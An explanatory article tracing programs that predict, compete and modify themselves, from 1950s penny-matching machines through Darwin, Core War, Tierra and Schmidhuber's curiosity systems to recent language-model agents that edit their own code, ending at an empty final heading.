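# Competing predictive programs that rewrite their own code

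## What it means for predictive programs to compete and rewrite themselves

Competing predictive programs that rewrite their own code make predictions about things they have not yet seen, compete against other programs, and alter themselves to do better. Each of these features is common on its own. A spam filter predicts, a chess engine competes, and almost any machine-learning system changes some of its stored numbers as it trains. Programs with all three features are rare, and the combination has no settled name. The relevant work is spread across programming games (which date back to 1961), artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in software), machine learning and, most recently, agents built on language models. An agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal or score. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can also write and edit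 code.

### Prediction and learning from error

A predictor is a program that guesses something it has not yet seen and receives a score for how close the guess was. A single artificial neuron, the basic unit of neural networks, is about the smallest example. In its simplest form, it multiplies an input by a stored number, called its weight, and outputs the product.

Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the input is 2. The neuron outputs 1. The right answer turns out to be 3, so the guess fell short by 2. A standard learning rule now adds to the weight the error times the input times a small constant called the learning rate, which limits how far any one example can move the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1:

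new weight = 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.9

Given the same input again, the neuron outputs 1.8, which is 1.2 too low, whereas before it was 2 too low. One more adjustment on the same example reduces the shortfall to 0.72. Training a large network works in essentially the same way, but adjusts billions of weights at once.

### Competition, and why habits lose

Predicting the move of another player who is also predicting is harder than predicting rain, which a forecast doesn't affect. The smallest game with this problem is matching pennies. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their coins together. The matcher wins a penny from the other player if the coins agree and loses one if they differ, so the game is zero-sum. Both players benefit from predicting each other, because a matcher who knows the opponent's next coin can copy it, and an opponent who knows the matcher's next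 coin can play the reverse.

Any predictable habit therefore loses to a player who spots it. If the opponent shows heads with probability p and the matcher always plays heads, the matcher wins a penny with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, an average gain of 2p − 1 per play. At p = 0.6 that comes to 20 pennies per hundred plays. If p is below one half, the matcher gains by playing tails instead. Showing heads and tails equally often is not enough to prevent this, because an opponent who strictly alternates loses every play to a matcher that plays the opposite of the opponent's previous coin. The only safe policy is to toss a fair coin every time, whatever has gone before. That policy neither wins nor loses on average, so a player hoping to profit has to depart from it, and each departure is a pattern that someone else could learn.

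In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Laboratories built rival machines that played matching pennies by predicting their opponent's choices. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (Hagelbarger, 1956) describes Hagelbarger's relay machine and presents it as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment. Claude Shannon's machine was simpler and used about half as many relays. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs both in software. Each machine sorts the recent past into eight situations, according to who won the last two plays and whether a player repeated or switched its coin in between. For each situation, Hagelbarger's machine keeps a running count, capped at three in either direction, of whether repeating or switching would have won. It follows the count while it is winning and plays at random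 after two straight losses in that situation. Shannon's machine uses only what the opponent did the last two times the situation arose. If the opponent did the same thing both times, the machine predicts the opponent will do it again. Otherwise it plays at random.

The two machines played each other for several thousand games, and Shannon's won "about 55-45". The software versions gave much the same result. Over ten games, Shannon's design averaged 55.8 wins per hundred plays, though it trailed in three of them after the first fifty plays, when neither program had much in memory. Ten games is a small sample, but they included 2,000 plays, of which Shannon's design won 1,128. If each play were a fair coin toss, its total would fall between about 955 and 1,045 95% of the time. Breazu and colleagues then added a third program, which searches the opponent's whole history for the longest recurring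 pattern. It beat Shannon's machine by 57.3 to 42.7 per hundred plays.

So the same machine looks strong or weak depending on its opponents, and in a contest its fitness, the score a selection process uses to keep or discard a program, depends on them too. The evaluator is whatever produces that score (a test, a program or a model), so it determines which changes survive. In matching pennies, it only has to compare two coins. Research papers and software are much harder to evaluate correctly, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI (2026)*, a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that "self-improvement is only as real as its verification".

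It also matters whether the rival adapts. A program tuned against a fixed opponent is competing, but the problem it has to solve doesn't change. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word co-evolution for cases where at least two parties change and each keeps reshaping the pressure on the other, so interacting or exchanging information is not enough. Biologists and computer scientists speak of Red Queen dynamics when every competitor must keep changing just to hold its place, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay where she is. An easy way to obtain an adapting rival is self-play, training in which a learner's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself.

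### Three depths of self-modification

Self-modification covers very different kinds of change, which the single neuron can illustrate. The shallowest is a change of weights, such as the step from 0.5 to 0.9 above, and changes to Hagelbarger's relay counts are of the same kind. Ordinary training is self-modification only in this weakest sense, because a programmer wrote the rule that adjusts the weight and chose the learning rate, and nothing the neuron computes can change either. The same is true of much larger networks. Self-play took neural networks to superhuman strength at Go and chess, but *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the learning algorithm was designed by humans and stayed fixed throughout.

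Changing the program can fit examples that training alone cannot. Suppose a second example arrives, in which the right answer for an input of 1 is 1. The first example needs a weight of 1.5 and the second a weight of 1, so training, which only adjusts the weight, cannot fit both. An edit to the program can make the neuron add a second stored number to the product. A weight of 2 and an added number of −1 then fit both examples exactly.

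Programmers have long used a narrow version of this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes self-modifying code in the older sense as a program that alters its own instructions while it runs, often for speed. Such code is routine in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another in shared memory. The newer version is slower and more deliberate. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, introduces a coding agent that edits its own source files and then runs as the edited version. In other systems, a separate language model edits the competing programs. The result may look identical from outside, but these programs are self-modifying only in a loose sense, because they do not edit themselves.

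The deepest change a program can make is to the procedure it uses to change itself. For the neuron, this could mean altering the learning rate. At 0.25 instead of 0.1, a single adjustment takes the weight from 0.5 to 1.5, and the guess becomes exactly 3, as it should be. At 0.6, the weight jumps to 2.9 and the guess to 5.8, which is further off than the guess it was meant to correct. With this input, each adjustment multiplies the error by 1 − 4r, where r is the learning rate, so at 0.6 the error grows by 40 per cent and changes sign every time. The neuron can recover from a bad weight after one wrong guess, but a bad learning rule spoils every later correction too. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes the more general point that the more open-ended a self-improving system becomes, the harder it is to ensure that it keeps improving and does not degenerate.

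The hyperagents of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues are a recent attempt to let programs revise how they modify themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten step turns test results into instructions for the next edit. A hyperagent combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications in one editable program, so later versions can change both. The program still cannot change the underlying language model, the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to build on.

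A system can rewrite itself at one depth without doing so at the shallower ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its program but never changes its model's weights. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats such a system as frozen weights plus changeable code, and argues that gains level off when the set of edits the system can reach is fixed and quality has an upper bound. But changeable code can enlarge that set, so frozen weights alone do not imply that improvement will level off, even if they probably impose a ceiling in the end.

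The depth of a change also doesn't determine whether it is an improvement. An older classification by Roman Yampolskiy, summarised in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), combines depth with improvement. Its lowest level is code that changes without necessarily improving, as in viruses that rewrite themselves. Its middle level is improvement within a fixed framework, and its highest is improvement in the ability to improve, which, according to the paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached. In the scheme used here, a program that rewrote its learning rule and got worse would still have changed at the deepest level. This separates the question of what a system was able to change from the question of whether the change helped, which needs its own evidence.

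### Emergent behaviour and volatility

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that arises from training, selection or interaction without anyone having written it into the system. Zong and colleagues cite simulated hide-and-seek agents that learned to use tools and to counter each other's tricks as the contest escalated. In Tierra, a world of self-copying programs from the early 1990s, parasites appeared. The term does not imply intention or danger. Calling a tactic emergent requires checking what the designers supplied, because the case is weaker if the tactic was already present in the starting code or described in a language model's training data.

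Volatility means large changes in strategy, score or winner, either from round to round or after a small change in code. The term is too loose to measure directly, but it covers at least three things that can be measured.

Programs can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. No ranking can describe these results, since any order places some program above another that beats it. Cycles also create a false appearance of progress. If A is the champion and selection keeps whatever beats the champion, then C replaces A, B replaces C, and A replaces B. Each new champion has beaten the previous one, but after three rounds A is champion again and nothing has improved. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to evolve Core War programs, counts these triplets.

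Sensitivity to small changes is a different property. One can measure it by changing a single instruction, replaying the same contest and comparing the scores. Kumar and colleagues report that small edits to a Core War program can change battle outcomes drastically. With a learning rate of 0.1, the neuron's error after ten adjustments on the first example is about 0.01. Changing only that rate to 0.6 raises the error to about 58.

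*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which language models revise code between rounds, and counts a lead change whenever a round's winner differs from the previous round's. In Core War, the lead changed 48.4% of the time with six players and 18.2% with two. Part of that gap is due to the number of players, since if each round's winner were drawn at random with equal odds, the lead would change five times in six with six players and half the time with two. Relative to those baselines, the six-player contests were still less stable, but by a smaller margin than the raw figures suggest. In both settings, the leader kept the lead more often than expected by chance.

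These measures can disagree. Two evenly matched programs may trade the lead forever without forming a cycle, because a cycle requires at least three programs. Three programs that never change can also form a perfect cycle, even when no small edit to them would make any difference.

### The main systems compared

The table below counts a system as predictive only if its score depends on how accurate its guesses are. Every system built on a language model contains a text predictor, but most don't count because they are scored on winning or completing tasks. Among the systems in the table, a generative adversarial network trains one neural network to produce fake images and another to tell them from real ones. AlphaStar learned a real-time strategy game in a league of opponents, some of which trained specifically to exploit its weaknesses. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and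 colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that improves agents together with the evaluators that judge them.

That last system comes closest to combining prediction, competition and self-modification. Some of its evaluators predict whether human reviewers accepted a paper, and the system can edit its own editing procedure. It is only partly competitive. New evaluators earn credit for rejecting work that earlier ones accepted, but agents and evaluators do not play a zero-sum game. The penny-matching machines of the 1950s combined pure prediction with pure competition, but they modified themselves only in the shallowest way.

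| System | Scored on its predictions | Competes | Deepest change | What makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penny-matching machines (1950s) | Yes | Yes | Weights (stored counts) | Fixed rule |
| Core War (1984) | No | Yes | Program | The program, while running |
| Tierra (early 1990s) | No | Yes, for processor time | Program | Mutation |
| Generative adversarial networks (2014) | One network of the two | Yes | Weights | Fixed training rule |
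| Hide-and-seek agents (2019) | No | Yes | Weights | Fixed training rule |
| AlphaStar (2019) | No | Yes | Weights | Fixed training rule |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | No | No | Program | The agent itself |
| CodeClash (2025) | No | Yes | Program | A separate language model |
| Digital Red Queen (2026) | No | Yes | Program | A separate language model |
| Hyperagents (2026) | On some tasks | No | Procedure | The agent itself |
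| Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) | Some evaluators | In part | Procedure | The agent itself |

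## Programs that fight and mutate in shared memory, 1961 to 2005

In August 1961, researchers at Bell Laboratories set programs against each other in one computer's memory. Their game, Darwin, began a line of systems in which programs copy themselves, destroy one another and compete for space. At first, people rewrote the programs between rounds. Later systems relied on random copying errors to change the programs, but this achieved little until the ecologist Thomas Ray designed a machine language in which programs could still work after such errors.

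### Darwin

Victor Vyssotsky proposed the Bell Laboratories game Darwin, and Douglas McIlroy coded its controlling program, the umpire, the same night. *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971), a letter by the two men and a third player, Robert Morris, recounts this history and reproduces the rules. Each player wrote a program, and many copies of every program shared an area of memory called the arena, usually 10,000 locations long. The umpire recorded which program occupied each location. A program could call the umpire to probe a location and identify its occupant, to kill the occupant, or to claim free space for a new copy. A player won by eliminating everyone else's programs.

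Only one program ran at a time. It kept control until it probed a protected location in another program, which then took over. Each program could protect up to twenty locations, so an attacker did best if it could guess which of its victim's locations were unprotected. McIlroy soon wrote a 15-location program that could probe and kill but not reproduce. With every location protected, it would have been impossible to kill, so the players lowered the limit.

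A couple of weeks into the game, Morris wrote a 44-location program that ended it. Once the program had found where an enemy began, it probed a location a small distance past that point. If the attack succeeded, it used the same distance on the next enemy. If it hit a protected location and lost control, it changed the distance the next time it ran. New copies started with a distance that had already worked.

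This was a very small learning program. It predicted that the next enemy would have the same gap as the last one, and it corrected a single stored number after a mistake, much as the penny-matching machines of the 1950s adjusted their counts. The prediction was good because all copies of an opponent's program normally protected the same locations. A number that had worked once worked again more often when the opponent had more copies, and the Bell Laboratories letter reports that the attack became deadlier as the enemy filled more of memory.

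Morris's design had no such advantage over variants of itself. When the players ran several versions with different protected locations, the populations rose and fell in turn. If version A grew at the expense of B, it became vulnerable to C, and so on in a cycle. The same kind of cycle, described earlier, thus appeared in the first known programming game.

The players, not the programs, rewrote the code to improve its strategy, and the rules let them study every program after each game. Sharing the code also discouraged cheating, which nothing physically prevented because the programs ran directly on the machine.

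### The rules of Core War

A. K. Dewdney, a computer scientist and *Scientific American* columnist, introduced Core War in May 1984. His game outlasted an earlier, different game with the same name. Stanford AI Lab's *Core War* (1978) proposes a contest to fill a disputed area of memory with one's own player number, and suggests that artificial intelligence might benefit because good play would need very intelligent programs.

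Core War's memory is a ring. The original version had 8,000 cells, numbered 0 to 7999, with cell 0 following cell 7999. Players write programs in Redcode, a small language in which each instruction fills one cell and gives addresses by counting forwards or backwards from itself. A simulator places two programs at random positions, without giving either one the other's location, and then executes one instruction from each in turn. After each instruction, a program continues at the next cell unless the instruction makes it jump.

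Any memory cell can hold either an instruction or a number, and the command MOV copies both. A program can therefore use MOV to copy itself, change its own instructions or overwrite its opponent's. A cell that holds only data is labelled DAT. Programs can read it, copy it or do arithmetic on it, but a program that tries to execute it dies. To win, a program has to make its opponent try to execute a DAT or something else that cannot run.

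The shortest working program is a single instruction, MOV 0, 1, which Dewdney called Imp. It copies the contents of the cell at distance 0 (itself) into the cell at distance 1 (the next one). If it starts in cell 100, its first three turns go as follows.

| Turn | Cell executed | Cell written | Cells that now hold MOV 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 100 and 101 |
| 2 | 101 | 102 | 100 to 102 |
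| 3 | 102 | 103 | 100 to 103 |

On each turn, the program writes the instruction it will execute on its next turn into the cell ahead, so it never reaches an empty cell. It travels around the ring, overwriting whatever is in the way.

An Imp seldom kills the program it overwrites. In *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*, Dewdney explains that the victim will probably jump back eventually into the part the Imp has overwritten, execute the MOV 0, 1 there, and become a second Imp following the first. Both programs are still running, so the battle is a draw. The defence takes two instructions. One puts a zero in the cell just before the program, where an Imp would arrive, and the other jumps back to the first so that the two repeat for ever.

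### Bombing, copying and searching

*Steal This Article!*, an introduction for new players, lists three simple ways to attack. A program can overwrite memory blindly (bombing), search for its opponent (scanning) or make more copies of itself (replication).

Dewdney's example of a bomber was Dwarf, which occupies four cells. The first cell holds a number, the target. The other three add 5 to the target, write a zero to the cell it points to, and jump back to the addition. The zeros land on every fifth cell, so any stationary program more than four cells long will eventually be hit. Dwarf itself survives because the memory size, 8,000, is a multiple of 5, so the bombs fall on the same cells in every circuit and land on either side of it. It needs three turns per bomb and 1,600 bombs per circuit, so an opponent may have up to 4,800 turns to act before it is hit. In a match between two Dwarfs,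 each wins 30 per cent of the time and the rest are draws.

In 1985, Dewdney's *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats* made replication more powerful by adding an instruction that splits a program into two streams of execution. The streams share their side's turns, so each of a thousand streams runs a thousand times more slowly than a single stream would, but a side loses only when all its streams have stopped. MICE, an eight-instruction replicator by Chip Wendell, used this instruction to place one copy after another about 833 cells further on, and each copy did the same.

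A scanner reads cells at intervals until it finds one that isn't empty, then concentrates its attack there. It uses some turns to search instead of attack, but wastes fewer attacks on empty cells.

The three styles beat one another in a rough cycle. A replicator tends to beat a bomber because it makes new copies faster than single bombs can destroy them all. A scanner tends to beat a replicator because the many copies are easy to find, and the scanner can overwrite each one with instructions that use up the opponent's turns. A bomber tends to beat a scanner because it is small and hard to locate, its bombs leave false targets throughout memory, and the scanner is usually a larger target itself. Some programs break this pattern, and many combine styles.

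The first international tournament, held in Boston, drew 31 entries. In the final round, MICE met CHANG1, which dropped bombs and also released a stream of Imps. Bombs killed some copies of MICE. Other copies detected that their first cell had been altered and shut themselves down, a built-in precaution against capture. In one battle a copy landed on CHANG1's main program and destroyed it, but by then enough Imps were running to keep CHANG1 alive until time ran out. All four battles between the two programs ended in draws. MICE won the trophy only because it had beaten the third finalist, another of Wendell's programs, while CHANG1 had drawn with it. With a different third finalist, CHANG1 might have won.

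### Why machine code breaks when it mutates

When a Core War program alters itself, as Dwarf does with its target, it follows its author's plan. Some of Dewdney's readers had already tried to find out whether such programs could improve without an author. Frederick Stahl wrote to him about creatures he had simulated on an IBM 650, which crawled through memory, ate any non-zero words and copied themselves with occasional random changes. Stahl gave up after one run, in which, according to Dewdney, a sterile mutant killed the only creature that could still reproduce. At Los Alamos, Steen Rasmussen let programs change at random in a memory modelled on Core War, but no complex, stable programs evolved there either.

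The obstacle is that ordinary machine languages are brittle. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, uses this term to mean that almost none of the possible programs work, so a random change almost always breaks something. Two features of these languages are the main causes.

The first is the number of different instructions. Redcode appears to have only about ten commands, but most of them carry one or two addresses, and each address can be interpreted in four ways. For the purposes of mutation, MOV 0, 1 and MOV 0, 2 count as different instructions. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* puts the total at about 10¹¹. Ten commands with two addresses each, four ways to interpret each address, and a memory of 8,000 cells would give about 10¹⁰. By the same reasoning, a processor with 32-bit instructions has 2³², or about four billion. Hardly any of these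 instructions would be useful at a given point in a program, so a random mutation there is unlikely to help.

The second is that a numerical address depends on the exact position of everything between an instruction and its target. Suppose a copying error inserts one harmless instruction into Dwarf, just after the addition. The final jump still goes back two cells, but it now lands on the inserted instruction and skips the addition. The bombing instruction also counts back two cells to find its target, so it reads the wrong cell. Dwarf keeps running but drops every bomb in the same place.

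Ray's language removes both features. It has 32 instructions, none of which contains a number, so five bits specify any of them and changing a single bit always produces another legal instruction. A program that needs a number has to build it by flipping and shifting bits. For jumps, Ray borrowed an idea from molecular biology, where one molecule finds another by its shape rather than its coordinates. A jump is followed by a short pattern made of two kinds of do-nothing instruction, which can stand for 0 and 1. If the pattern is 0001, for example, the machine searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues from there. The jump therefore still works if a mutation inserts an extra instruction between it and its target.

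These programs can still break. According to Ray, four of the five possible one-bit changes to a do-nothing instruction turn it into something else and destroy the pattern. The fifth, which turned out to be very important, turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, leaving a readable pattern with a different meaning.

### Tierra

Ray built the language into Tierra, a computer he simulated in software partly for safety. Its memory usually held 60,000 instructions. He started it with a single 80-instruction program, the ancestor. The ancestor finds the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, allocates a block of memory of that size, and calls a routine that copies the program into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then receives its own processor, and the parent starts again.

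Each program gets a small slice of processor time in turn. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. It usually removes the oldest first, but programs that make errors are moved up its queue. A program's fitness is the number of descendants it leaves before the reaper removes it, not a score that someone assigns.

The changes come from errors that Ray deliberately introduced. The system flips about one bit at random for every 10,000 instructions executed, and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At the copying rate, between one in 12 and one in 31 of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

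Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray traces one to a single flipped bit. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its end with 1110. Flipping the last bit of the third instruction in the first pattern makes the two identical. The mutant then identifies the start of its copying routine as its own end, calculates its length as 45 instructions, and copies only that much. Its offspring has no copying routine, but when it calls one, the machine searches nearby memory for the right pattern, finds it in a neighbour, and runs the code there. The parasite multiplies faster than its host because it has only 45 instructions to copy.

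A parasite also depends on its host. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within reach, so their calls fail and the reaper removes them. The hosts then recover, and so do the parasites. Ray found that this cycle could continue indefinitely.

Resistant hosts then evolved, many of them 79 instructions long. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of these, it reproduced a little and then died out. Some communities of such hosts kept parasites out for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite got in. Its only difference from the original parasite was that seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one. Ray tested 14 other 51-instruction parasites against the resistant host and none could invade, so the invasion depended on that particular change.

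In another line, hosts that Ray called hyper-parasites took over the parasites. When a parasite borrowed a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine put the host's address and length into the parasite's processor, and from then on the parasite copied the host. Hyper-parasites drove parasites to extinction, leaving communities of genetically similar programs. Programs of 61 instructions then arose in these communities. They could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back. Programs of 27 instructions then settled in the gaps between them and intercepted control as it passed.

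The case for emergence is strong for the particular tricks that appeared and weaker for the general possibility of such tricks, which Ray's rules had left open. Ray had designed the ancestor, the language, the search for patterns, the error rates and the reaper. He had also decided that a program could write only in its own memory but could read and execute any program's code, which is the access parasites need. He knew that such rules would determine which relationships were possible, and his paper lists parasitism among the examples. But he had not written the parasites. The ancestor's code contains only what it needs to reproduce, and he told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he had "no idea" so many types would appear.

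Evolution also made the programs more efficient. Ray reports that they sped up their own reproduction by a factor of 5.75 in a few hours. The smallest, according to the Messenger, needed 22 instructions. The programs also came to do several steps of a loop in each pass to save on jumps, which is a standard technique among human programmers.

### Instability in Tierra

Long runs progressed unevenly. When Ray allocated processor time to favour neither small nor large programs, programs of 80 to 89 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. These later communities alternated between long periods in which one or two program lengths dominated and chaotic periods in which, at worst, no program produced offspring even of its own length.

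Two communities died out shortly after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. The error rate per instruction had stayed the same, so longer programs picked up more errors each time they copied themselves. At Ray's usual rates, an 80-instruction program picks up 0.03 to 0.08 errors per copy, and a 1,400-instruction program picks up 0.56 to 1.4. Few copies of the longer program would be accurate, and Ray suggests that the genomes may have "melted".

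Populations could become unstable even without mutation, and a difference of one or two instructions in program length could change how they behaved. In a separate set of trials, Ray turned mutation off and ran a 79-instruction replicator against one longer replicator at a time. Against lengths of 80 and 81, the two populations settled into a small, repeating cycle. Against 82, they did the same for about four million instructions and then became chaotic, with neither side ahead. The 93-instruction program died out after about six million instructions. An 89-instruction program died out in under one million because it needed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal to reproduce.

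Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended, but that is doubtful. Later runs eventually stopped producing anything new. In 1997, Mark Bedau and colleagues compared a similar system with the fossil record and did not find the continuing growth in evolutionary activity that living things show. However, their system had no parasites and allowed little interaction, and these had driven most of Tierra's novelty. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's own programs and found that it did not grow either.

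### Avida's private memory

Chris Adami, Titus Brown and Charles Ofria modeled Avida on Tierra. It is also a world of self-copying programs, but each program has a private memory, so no program can read or run another's code. This prevents parasites from arising as they did in Tierra, where a program without a copying routine could use a neighbor's.

Experiments are easier to interpret in Avida than in Tierra. A program may spread in Tierra because of its own code, its neighbours' code or its position in memory, whereas in Avida the reason is much more likely to be its own code. Evolutionary biologists, notably Richard Lenski, have used Avida extensively. But the arms race between parasites and hosts, Tierra's most striking feature, depended on the access to other programs' code that Avida removed.

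### Breeding Core War programs

Ray thought it unlikely that Core War programs would ever be able to evolve, but he had in mind programs that mutate as they copy themselves. A separate program can instead handle selection from outside the arena. It generates candidates, makes them fight, keeps those that score well and produces altered versions for the next round. The candidates don't need to reproduce, and a broken one just loses a few battles.

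*Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (Maliukov, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Andersen in 2001 and by Corno and colleagues in 2003 as early attempts to evolve programs for Core War. Corno's group continued until 2005. These efforts worked mainly in small memories, probably because there are fewer possible programs to search. With ten commands, two addresses each and four ways to read an address, a memory of 8,000 cells allows about 10¹⁰ different instructions, while one of 800 cells allows about 10⁸. For a program five instructions long, the smaller memory reduces the number of possible programs from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10⁴⁰.

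A small memory probably helps selection in other ways. A bomb dropped at random is ten times as likely to hit a given cell in a memory of 800 cells as in one of 8,000, so even a crude candidate wins now and then. Without those wins, every early candidate would score about the same, and selection could not favor the better ones. A blind sweep of the memory also takes a tenth of the time, so battles can be shorter and the same computer can test more candidates.

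Maliukov and colleagues later evolved programs in ordinary 8086 machine language for a contest, derived from Core War, that Israeli high-school students enter. They started from random code. Because changes easily break machine code, they wrote a grammar of legal instructions and allowed only changes that obeyed it. Each program fought 200 battles against one human-written winner from a past year. Its score in those battles counted most toward its fitness, but it also earned smaller rewards for surviving longer and for writing to new parts of memory. The reward for writing was needed because programs evolved to survive without extra encouragement but seldom evolved to write, and a program that doesn't write to memory is unlikely to damage its opponents.

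Maliukov and colleagues bred a separate program for each opponent and did not look for one that could beat them all. Each program exploited weaknesses in the opponent it had trained against. The opponents stayed the same, so they did not co-evolve with the programs. In Digital Red Queen, by contrast, a language model edits the programs and the set of opponents changes.

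## Predictors that bet against each other and rewrite themselves, 1990 to 2002

Programs in Core War and Tierra survived or died according to what they did to memory, not how accurately they predicted anything. From 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed learning systems that competed over prediction. His first two designs were pairs of neural networks that changed only their weights. By 1997 he had designed a pair of programs that bet against each other on the results of computations and could alter the probabilities that generated their own instructions. That system is the closest early match to the programs described at the start because it predicts, competes and modifies itself.

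### A controller that profits from a predictor's mistakes

In the 1990 design, one network, the controller, chooses actions, and another, the model, predicts their results. The model learns by reducing its prediction errors, much as the single neuron did. The controller receives those errors as its reward. If the controller has no other reward, the two networks play a zero-sum game.

Schmidhuber (2019) explains in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* that the purpose was exploration. A learner that acts at random spends much of its time on things it already predicts well. The controller instead looks for situations where the model is still wrong. As the model learns from these situations, its errors shrink and the controller has to look elsewhere.

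This works well in many predictable worlds but can fail when part of the world is random. Suppose the controller can turn towards a lamp that follows a simple rule or a television showing white noise. On successive visits to the lamp, the model's error is 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Its error on the television is always 0.5, because there is no pattern to learn. After one visit to the lamp, the controller will always get more reward from the television.

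In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the controller for the fall in the model's error instead of the error itself. The lamp then yields rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the television yields none. As *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) points out, the controller therefore stops seeking out observations that are fully predictable or can never be predicted. A 1995 version also rewarded only observations that changed the model, basing the reward on how far each one shifted the model's estimated probabilities.

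The correction also ended the zero-sum contest, because the controller now earned the most reward by choosing actions that most improved the model. The 1997 betting system brought the contest back, but in a form that did not reward watching a noisy television.

### Code units that try to be unpredictable

Schmidhuber's other early contest, predictability minimization, appeared as a report in 1991 and in a journal in 1992. It was designed to describe data without repeating information. An encoder network turns each input, such as an image, into a row of numbers between 0 and 1, called code units. A predictor network receives all the units except one and predicts the missing value. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce its error and the encoder to increase that error.

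Suppose there are eight equally common input patterns and three code units. At first, the third unit might repeat the first. The predictor then soon learns to predict it perfectly, and the code can distinguish only four patterns. The encoder can increase the predictor's error by making the third unit carry information that the other two lack. Ideally, every pattern gets its own combination of three zeros and ones. Each unit is then on half the time regardless of the other two, so the predictor can do no better than output 0.5. The product of the three probabilities, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/8, is how often each pattern occurs.

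A 1992 proof supports this account for binary codes, showing that the encoder does best when each unit varies as much as possible and the other units don't help predict it. In image experiments published in 1996, simple versions of the method developed units that detected bars at particular angles and spots that contrasted with their surroundings. Neuroscientists had already found similar detectors in animals' visual systems. Nothing in the training rule specifies bars or spots, so these detectors are a fairly clear case of emergent behaviour.

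Both designs later became part of a dispute about generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Schmidhuber argues that these networks are a special case of his 1990 system. In his account, the network that generates images corresponds to a controller that receives no input from its environment, and the network that classifies them corresponds to a model that predicts a single bit indicating whether the controller's output belongs to a given set of real examples. The match also requires replacing the controller's output with a real example in a fixed share of trials.

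The 2014 paper, as Schmidhuber quotes it, distinguishes its method from predictability minimization because competition is "the sole training criterion" in the new method but only assists some other task in the old one. He replies that he had also trained the older networks by competition alone, and the passages he quotes from his 1996 and 1999 papers support him. But he acknowledges that, as far as he knows, no paper on predictability minimization explicitly proposed using it to generate new data. He therefore has a strong claim to the idea of training two networks on opposite objectives, and the 2014 paper to the application that made such networks famous.

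### How the betting works

In both contests, people decided in advance what the predictor had to predict. Schmidhuber's "What's Interesting?" (1997) and, more fully, "Exploring the Predictable" (2002) describe a system that also chooses what to predict. It has two modules with the same design, which he called the left brain and the right brain. Each stores probabilities for the instructions a program might contain.

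A round of betting has four steps:

1. The modules jointly compose a program. The system draws its instructions using the probabilities of both modules, so either one can in effect veto a program by making its instructions unlikely. The program may act on the outside world, on the system's memory or on both, and its last part computes an answer, such as yes or no.
2. Each module can bet on the answer before the program runs. If the predictions are the same, there is no bet.
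3. If they differ, the system runs the program. The module that was wrong pays its stake to the module that was right.
4. The loser learns from the result. In the simplest version, the system copies the winner onto the loser.

Suppose the program moves a robot one step forward, checks for a wall, and writes 1 into a memory cell if there is one and 0 if there isn't. The left module predicts 1 and the right module predicts 0, with one point at stake. The robot finds a wall, so the left module's score rises from 0 to 1 and the right module's falls from 0 to −1. The system then replaces the right module with a copy of the left. Both now predict 1, so the left module can't win another point with the same program. It can win more only if new changes to the modules make them disagree again.

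As in matching pennies, a module that is right with probability q earns an average of 2q − 1 points from a one-point bet. Suppose past bets suggest that the left module will be right 80 per cent of the time and the right module 70 per cent. The expected gain would then be 0.6 points for the left module and 0.4 for the right. The two estimates cannot both be correct, since the probabilities of opposite answers must add up to 100 per cent, but each module's record favours accepting the bet. On white noise, q is 0.5, so the expected gain is zero. Schmidhuber also allows for deducting a small amount for every computing step, which would turn zero into a loss. The modules need not calculate any of this, because changes that lead to profitable bets are more likely to survive.

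The bets therefore concentrate on questions that at least one module confidently gets wrong. The agent can also limit its predictions to some computable aspect of its surroundings and ignore the random rest, which *Artificial curiosity based on discovering novel algorithmic predictability through coevolution* (Schmidhuber, 1999) presents as the main difference from earlier exploring agents. For instance, it cannot predict each dot on a noisy screen, but it may be able to predict whether the screen will be on.

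### What happened in the betting experiments

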